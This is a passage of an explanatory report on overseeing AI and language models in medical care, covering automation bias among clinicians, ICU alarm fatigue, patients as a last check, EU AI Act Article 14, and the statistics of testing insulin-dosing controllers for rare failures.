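Doctors are not always so easily influenced by a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show that they caught any particular error.

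People can also reject advice they should have taken. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found that cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed the condition, a narrowing of a heart valve, 20.6% of the time. An AI system identified every case correctly, but the cardiologists' reporting changed little when they had its advice, particularly among the most experienced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. These percentages therefore won't carry over exactly to glucose or heart data from a watch.

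### Watching, and too many alarms

A person watching a system usually relies on an alarm to know when to step in. Intensive care units already depend on alarms, and they have far too many. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. A nurse with two such patients would hear one about every 53 seconds. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, which is about an alarm fatigue questionnaire, gives a lower estimate of 100 to 400 a day per bed, and *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* gives a higher one of 950 to 987 a day per patient.

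The sources also give two different figures for mistaken alarms, which can both be right because an accurate alarm may need no action. The paper on coping strategies cites a study in which 15.3% of alarms were false, while the one on alarm fatigue reports that over 80% need no action. If a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds, the monitor has measured it correctly, but the nurse has nothing to do. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* formally defines an alarm as actionable only if someone should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline.

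If 80% of 820 alarms need no action, the nurse still has to find the 164 that do. A language model might help by filtering the alarms, but the nurse would then see only those it let through and could not catch one it had wrongly suppressed. To check the filter, someone would have to review the suppressed alarms later.

Supervising the system also gets harder as the system improves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this the "irony of automation", meaning that people are least prepared for the rare failures in which they are most needed. If the system fails after a year of trouble-free automatic control, a parent may have forgotten how to work out a child's dose by hand.

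### Patients as the last check

Monitoring and intervening take expert judgement, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), so the job usually goes to specialists in the field or people trained to detect AI failures. Most patients are neither. They do know some things a doctor doesn't, such as what they ate, whether they finished it and how they feel. Someone who has managed type 1 diabetes for 20 years may also judge their own doses better than many doctors would. But hardly anyone can tell from a watch's heart trace whether "normal rhythm" is correct.

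The best direct evidence is about whether patients ask for a second opinion. *Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (2025) analysed 3,566,626 recordings from a mobile heart monitor in China. An AI system had read the recordings, and users asked for a cardiologist's review of 1.35% of them. Even when the AI system had reported the syndrome, an extra electrical pathway in the heart that can cause a dangerously fast beat, users asked for a review of only about 12% of the recordings, judging by the published counts. Some users may have seen a doctor elsewhere, and the figures don't measure whether users would have recognised an error. Still, the low rates suggest that a "request a review" button will not correct many mistakes by itself.

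Patients also can't rely on tone to spot an unsafe answer. In Guo and colleagues' blinded comparison of glucose explanations, diabetes clinicians rated the language model's answers 4.37 out of 5 on average, and answers written by clinicians 3.58. The largest difference was in empathy. Raters flagged major safety concerns equally rarely for both, in three of 432 ratings. These are good results for the model, but a patient who received one of the few unsafe answers might well find it as warm and clear as the rest. Guo and colleagues write that their results do not show that the system is suitable for unsupervised use.

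*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to check. Patients are at a disadvantage here because they have fewer ways to check than doctors do. The Diabetes Technology Network UK's advice to "sense check" any setting a model suggests therefore protects an experienced pump user much better than someone diagnosed last month.

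### What Article 14 requires

European law will require makers to plan for these problems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside assessor must review. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with safeguards that match its risks and its degree of autonomy. The people in charge must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

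- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions.
- Stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all.
- Stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A pump that doses by itself could probably satisfy it with clear displays, good alarms and a way to stop or override the controller. Awareness of automation bias is also a fairly weak protection, to judge by the trial in Pakistan, where every doctor had 20 hours of training and flawed advice still lowered their scores. (Without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can say how much the training helped.)

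A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals have this duty, but people using a device at home for personal purposes do not, even though they have the least training.

None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the postponement the European Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety law. The later date applies to medical devices.

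The duties may also be narrower than they look. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), on the provisional deal reached in May, describes a plan to limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones. Before the final vote, Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market when the rules start do not have to comply unless their makers significantly modify them. On that basis, a company could sell an insulin app in early 2028 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as it made no significant changes to the app.

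### Designs that researchers have tested

Showing people the underlying signal is the most obvious way to help them catch errors, but it is not enough. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes a screen that does this well, with the raw trace and key measurements beside the system's findings, which clinicians can confirm, change or reject. But the doctors who accepted wrong diagnoses in Novotny's study had the trace too.

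Showing doctors the right part of an ECG may not be enough either. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) had 23 doctors diagnose ECGs with no help, with the relevant segments marked, or with a written diagnosis. Doctors spent half their viewing time on those segments when they were marked, compared with 31% when they weren't. Their accuracy rose from 56% with no help to 66% with marked segments, but the study was so small that this could be chance. With the written diagnosis, accuracy reached 80%. All the help was correct, so the study didn't test whether doctors catch bad advice.

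Language models can also write out their reasoning, which should give doctors something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 without an explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who received the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis.

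Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures barely support this. Doctors accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the wrong ones that came without it. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%), so part of the gain may have come from better advice.

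The ranked list was worse. When its top answer was wrong, doctors adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, although there were only seven such cases. In the last round of Novotny's study, by contrast, junior doctors did best overall when they chose from four diagnoses. But one of the four was always correct, which no real system can guarantee, and the doctors had already seen the same ECGs twice.

Some evidence supports asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they see it only as a second opinion. Wrong advice can still mislead them, though. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists answered before they saw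 any advice and could then change their answers. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and wrong advice lowered it by 7%. A diabetes app could ask the user to guess the carbohydrate in a meal before it displays the model's estimate, so that the user would at least notice a large gap between the two.

A warning based on other models has shown the clearest benefit against planted errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 doctors with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, this group also saw an accuracy rating, averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a red, amber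 or green light. The group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the doctors received both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped.

An insulin app could ask the model the same question several times and have a person check only when the answers disagree. Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more errors that way. The method would also miss any error the model makes every time, such as Claude's error with the cheese sandwich.

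### Where a person can protect the patient

Defenders of human oversight can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it counts only against badly designed oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching oversight to the stakes and reserving individual approval for the most valuable decisions or the most vulnerable people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly suggests limiting what an agent may do alone, which saves people's attention for decisions that need their judgement. It also suggests measuring how well the oversight works. A hospital could do that by planting a few known errors among the cases and counting how many its staff find, as long as it removed the errors before anyone acted on them. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) adds that counting how often clinicians accept advice misses other ways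 they use it successfully. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a useful test because of it.

The argument that people will catch the model's mistakes is strongest when the model acts rarely. If it proposes a new pump setting every two weeks, the person can spend ten minutes comparing the setting with their records, or ask a nurse. They couldn't spend ten minutes on each of 288 doses a day, because that would take 48 hours.

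It also helps if the person can undo the action. A user of LoopInsights can restore an old setting with one tap, but cannot remove the insulin that the pump has already delivered under the new one. A careful designer would therefore have new settings start in the morning, when the user is awake to notice a fall in blood sugar.

Checking the device's original data helps people catch the model's errors much more than the sensor's. If the model misstates a glucose reading, the person can see the correct one on the continuous glucose monitor's display. But if the sensor is wrong, the display shows the same false number that the model received, and only a finger-prick test or the person's symptoms will reveal the error.

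On this evidence, a capable reviewer can provide useful protection when a model proposes pump settings, or when it drafts an ECG report that a doctor will read alongside the trace before starting treatment. The Swedish figures suggest that some errors will still get through, so the model itself needs to be fairly accurate. People checking carbohydrate estimates at dinner provide less protection, because they are likely to question only absurd numbers. Someone who receives an explanation of their own ECG can hardly check it at all.

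A person who approves doses one at a time also cannot see a pattern across users, such as consistently low estimates for West African dishes. Someone who later reviews many users' records could find it, but by then the users will have taken the doses.

When a controller doses insulin every five minutes, a person can set the limits beforehand, respond to a rare and well-chosen alarm, and review the record the next day. They cannot judge each dose, especially while asleep. Overnight, the patient's safety has to depend on fixed limits and on a controller that was reliable before anyone connected it to a pump.

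## How much testing would show that such a system is safe?

Before anyone lets a controller run overnight, they need to know how often it fails badly, and an average score is a poor guide to that. Suppose a controller keeps someone's glucose in range 75% of the time for 999 days, then gives them a fatal dose of insulin on the thousandth. If that last day counts as zero, the average is still 74.9%. A safer controller that kept glucose in range 74% of the time every day would rank lower.

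Accuracy per decision can mislead too, because a controller makes many decisions. If an agent is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 6% chance of making 288 decisions in a day without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 75%. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who ran hospital agents repeatedly on the same tasks, mention measuring the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. This suits a pump better than average accuracy does, although it treats a dose that is wrong by 0.1 units the same as one that is wrong by ten.

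### Thirty million clean decisions

Suppose testers count only serious failures and have not seen any. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean run a 5% chance is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

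Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or lost limbs from damaged blood vessels. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in one study and 12% in another. Similarly, on each of 20 tasks, one of Bellibatlu's agents either placed an order on every run or omitted it on every run, but the rule allows for inconsistency on up to 15% of tasks.

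An insulin controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 × 365, or 105,120, decisions a year. To show that fewer than one in ten million is a serious failure, it needs 30 million clean decisions:

30,000,000 ÷ 105,120 ≈ 285 patient-years

The test could follow 285 people for a year or 1,140 people for three months. If one serious failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to roughly 450 patient-years.

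Whether a failure rate of one in ten million is strict enough depends on the number of users and the harm each failure causes. A single user would experience a failure about once in 95 years, but 100,000 users would together experience about 1,050 a year. That might be tolerable if each failure caused mild low blood sugar that a glass of juice could fix, but certainly not if it caused a death.

The published simulations cover far less than 285 patient-years. DiabAgent's 212 three-day tasks add up to 1.7 patient-years for each model, and the 2,000 simulated days in Sarkar's study add up to 5.5. A simulator could run for 285 patient-years, but the result would apply only to patients and faults like those its programmers included.

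The problem is harder for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken existing fleets tens or hundreds of years, so test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they were sold. The figure of 285 patient-years looks manageable for a large trial, but it is too low because the decisions are not independent.

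### Decisions that fail together

When a controller makes 96 decisions in one night from the same glucose sensor, the night is closer to one test than to 96. If the sensor reads too high all night, every decision is based on the same false information, and if the sensor works, all 96 decisions are easy.

Some failures depend on the person. A controller might work well for everyone except people on night shifts, because it handles their meal and sleep patterns badly. A trial of 285 day workers could produce 30 million decisions without a failure and still give no information about this problem. For faults of this kind, the formula should use the number of people, and 3 ÷ 285 is about one in 95. More than a thousand people in every 100,000 could have a trait that makes the controller dangerous for them, and the trial might still have included none of them.

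Recruiting 1,140 people for three months lowers that limit to one in 380, with the same number of decisions. But a short trial can miss problems that take time to appear, such as those caused by changes in insulin needs between winter and summer. Testers can also deliberately recruit unusual patients. This finds more faults than a random sample of the same size, but the results don't show the failure rate among ordinary users.

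Test tasks cluster in the same way. Bellibatlu's 20 tasks came from only two groups of similar tasks, so even the 15% limit was too favorable to the agent. The DiabAgent tasks are variations on 32 situations.

The rule of three also assumes that nobody changes the system during the test. In practice, developers fix failures as they find them and carry on testing, and they then want to know how likely the system is to fail in a way they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from 1953 that can estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. The older method uses the number of species met exactly once. If six kinds of failure have each occurred once in 10,000 test days, the chance that the next day brings a new kind is about 6 in 10,000.

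Developers who check such an estimate every day and stop testing when it looks low enough will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. The new method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often they check. In tests on records of coding agents, its limits were tighter than the older method's, even when the older method made no allowance for repeated checks.

The basic method needs independent inputs drawn from real use, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with nights and people. An extension handles test inputs that differ from real use in a known way. The method also puts an upper limit only on how often new kinds of failure appear, not on how severe they are. A new kind that occurs once in 100,000 days could be a badly worded message or a fatal dose.

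### Safer than what?

No insulin treatment is perfect, so a realistic test compares the system with an alternative. Whether the system passes can depend on which alternative is chosen.

The best figures are for carbohydrate counting. *Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications* (2025) reports on 53 people with type 1 diabetes who estimated the carbohydrates in meals that a hospital kitchen had weighed. Their estimates were off by 21 grams on average, compared with 13.1 grams for the app SNAQ and 24 grams for the app Calorie Mama. In an older study, *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, 19 people were off by an average of 27.9 grams unaided and 12.3 grams with the phone system GoCARB.

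The older study also counted errors of 20 grams of carbohydrate or more. A 20-gram error changes the dose by two units for someone who takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. This count allows a rough comparison with the five best-measured photographs in Diabettech's test of language models.

| Who or what estimated the meal | Estimates wrong by about 20 g or more |
|---|---|
| People, unaided | 41% |
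| People with GoCARB | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |

The meals were different, and five photographs are very few, so the exact ranking means little. Still, all three models did at least as well as unaided people. Street maintains that people's estimates at least vary less than the models' do, but the 2025 study found no significant difference in consistency between people and the two apps. (Neither app is one of the chatbots Street tested.)

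People's errors tend to be in the safer direction, however. *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues, 2020) analysed 692 meals whose carbohydrate content 50 adults had estimated during ordinary life. The adults underestimated about 63% of the meals, and they underestimated meals above 100 grams of carbohydrate by an average of 29 grams. All four of Street's models overestimated on average, which is the more immediate danger because it leads to low glucose. GPT-5.4's average excess on the best-measured foods was 1.2 units of insulin a meal.

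At least one model looks bad when the worst errors are compared. The largest overestimate among the 692 meals was 70 grams, or seven units at the same ratio. Gemini 2.5 Pro once overestimated a 34-gram meal by enough to add 11.3 units, though Street asked each model about those five photographs roughly 2,500 times, which gave it more chances to produce an extreme answer. A person could reasonably prefer a model to their own guess because of its average error, or refuse to use it because of its worst errors.

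Matching professionals' accuracy is a higher standard, but how high depends on what the professionals may look up. AJMC reports that NutriBench, an AI tool that estimates carbohydrate from written meal descriptions, matched or exceeded dietitians' accuracy, particularly when the dietitians had no nutrition references.

Automated ECG reading shows a similar reversal. In the Swedish study of heart-rhythm reports, 9% of the software's diagnoses were false, and just under 4% were still false after doctors had checked them. If 6% of a language model's diagnoses were false, it would do better than the software alone but worse than the software with a doctor. Both of the study's figures leave out patients whose abnormal rhythm the software missed, so a model could also improve its score by reporting fewer abnormalities.

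If a watch doesn't check its wearer's heart rhythm, often nobody does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 wearers have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, and the watch detects 80 of them but also alerts 1% of the healthy wearers, which is 99 people. More than half of its alerts are false, but without the watch, none of the 80 would have received a warning. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on what happens to the 99 healthy people. A language model that told them to take a drug would do much more harm than one that told them to see a doctor.

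The hardest comparison for a language model that doses insulin is with the automated controllers people already use, known as closed loops. Trials of these controllers measure glucose and don't usually report how often the controllers make wrong decisions. *Effectiveness of Wearable Devices for Diabetes Management*, an overview of earlier reviews, compares closed loops with pumps that display sensor readings but leave more of the dosing to the user. Closed loops lowered average glucose in 12 studies with 642 participants and reduced an index of low glucose in seven studies with 396 participants. The overview rates the first result as moderately certain and the second as less certain.

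In the DiabAgent simulations, five language models each made one decision an hour. Only one of them beat OpenAPS when OpenAPS made decisions every 15 minutes, but all five beat it when it was also limited to one an hour.

A fair test compares the model with the treatment a particular patient would otherwise use. The same model could be an improvement for someone who guesses the insulin dose for every meal and injects by hand, but a danger to someone with a modern closed-loop system, so a regulator could approve it for the first group only.

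### One update on every pump

If 100,000 people each estimate the carbohydrate in their own dinners, some take too much insulin and others too little, and hospitals see a fairly steady number of emergencies. If they all rely on one model, and an update makes it overestimate carbohydrate by 20 grams, they all take two extra units of insulin on the same evening.

A failure rate averaged over a year doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. One serious failure in ten million decisions is about three a day among 100,000 users, if the failures are independent. The same yearly rate could come from a single faulty update that harms 1,050 people in one night, with no other failures that year. Emergency services could cope with the first pattern but perhaps not the second.

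How much a developer can do about this depends on who runs the model. Diabettech compares three ways to add one to a home-built insulin system:

- The user pastes data into a chatbot and gets whichever version the supplier is running that day.
- The app contacts the model through the user's own account. It can check the answers before it displays them, but its developer never sees them and gets no warning when an update changes them.
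- The developers run a service for everybody. They can lock the version, record the advice and what people did with it, and return to an earlier version within an hour.

Only the third arrangement lets developers find out whether the feature is safe. With it, though, a bad version reaches everyone at once, and in Diabettech's view the volunteers who run it become medical device manufacturers.

Locking the model version prevents unexpected changes, but it also keeps known faults, and suppliers eventually retire old models. The developer then has to decide how much to retest. The nightly check that Innolitics proposes would catch a large change. But if the model passed all 1,000 cases in such a check, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At 288 decisions a day, that is nearly one failure per user per day. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would have to pass 30,000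 cases.

A developer can get more from a retest by running the old and new versions on the same stored readings and examining every case in which the doses differ noticeably. This is much quicker than starting the testing again, but it won't reveal errors that both versions share or show how patients would have responded to the new doses.

Aviation builds confidence in a new aircraft type gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, whereas test flights before certification might number only about 1,000. Those tests cannot establish that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole life, but together with checks on the design, they need to justify only the first six months or so with a small fleet. If no failures occur in that time, that record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months.

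A maker of insulin controllers could do the same. Suppose 100 people use the system for six months without a serious failure. That is 5.3 million decisions, which puts the failure rate below about one in 1.8 million. If 1,000 people then use it for another six months, also without a serious failure, the limit falls to about one in 19 million. Both figures again assume independence. The second group runs a smaller risk than it would have without the first, and if the system has a common fault, 100 people are exposed to it instead of 100,000.

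Counting error-free decisions to show that a model is safe only works if the model stays the same. Strictly speaking, the count returns to zero with each new version, because a different system made the earlier decisions. Supporters who want to improve models through frequent updates therefore give up some of the evidence that use would otherwise provide.

Test results for fixed safety limits lose much less of their value when the supplier updates the model, because the limits are ordinary code that the update doesn't change. If a program never lets the pump deliver more than 0.45 units in five minutes, engineers can check that by reading and testing the program, without waiting for 30 million decisions. The more danger these limits remove, the less the developer has to prove about the model. The remaining tests can focus on errors the limits don't catch, such as misclassifying a leak as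 an unreported meal.

### From recorded data to a controlled trial

Developers can collect evidence in stages, with each stage exposing patients to somewhat more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open | Language models that have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Misread signals, invented facts, answers that vary | What happens when someone acts on the output | Many, including CGM-Agent |
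| Simulation | The effect of doses over days, and rare faults on demand | Bodies and faults that nobody programmed | DiabAgent and LLM-T1D |
| Silent running beside current care | Lost connections, real sensor faults, absurd commands | What the model's doses would have done | Apparently no insulin controller |
| Supervised use by a few people | How real bodies and real users respond | Uncommon failures | Apparently no insulin controller |
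| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better than with other treatment | Very rare failures | Apparently no insulin controller |

Tests on recorded data are cheap. Street spent about £150 to put 490 conversations through TuneMyBG, the app that packages pump data for chatbots. Its developer, who withdrew the app after Street published the results, could have run the same test before selling it. Most research on glucose and language models is at this stage. For example, *Empowering digital health management with on-device large language models for glucose prediction* (Zhu, Howson and Nevado-Holgado, 2026) describes small models that can predict glucose on a person's own device. The question-and-answer part of the FDA's proposed competency tests would also belong at this stage, as long as the models had not memorised the test data.

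The software can run silently beside thousands of people's existing pumps, without controlling them, and record 30 million decisions at no risk to those people. This is a good way to count commands that are wrong whatever happens next, such as a dose of 14 units instead of 1.4, but it cannot show whether a dose would have helped.

The move to supervised use can be gradual. AJMC describes research on AI-driven insulin adjustment that reduced doctors' oversight step by step, while automatic safeguards checked for signs of harm. Glucose control improved significantly. The same article covers the six-month randomised trial in which AI advice on insulin doses matched that of physicians. These studies show that such trials are feasible, but they provide no evidence about the safety of language models, because AJMC does not describe either system as a language model.

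Researchers have tested some language models in randomised trials in related work. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, a review of chatbots for conditions such as diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure, lists a trial of GPT-3 with 97 adults with obesity. Many of the other studies it lists are technical evaluations, including one with 21 test samples. The Kenyan trial of clinical advice was far larger, but its model worked from clinicians' notes and only gave the clinicians advice.

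ChatGPT's health feature and Google's Health Coach are already available to consumers, but neither company's launch announcement gives trial results for advice based on live sensor data. The lack of such results may be acceptable for a suggestion to go for a walk, provided the company watches for harm and knows which users take insulin.

Even a successful trial of a language model that doses insulin would leave a good deal unknown. If 200 people used it for six months without a serious failure, the rule of three would put the rate of such failures below one in 3.5 million decisions, or below 3 in 200 people for faults that depend on the person. According to Innolitics, the FDA concedes that some of the clinical tests it is considering may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how large they should be. A successful 200-person trial could justify a first release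 of a locked model to a few hundred more people, but not switching the system on for everyone who owns a compatible pump.
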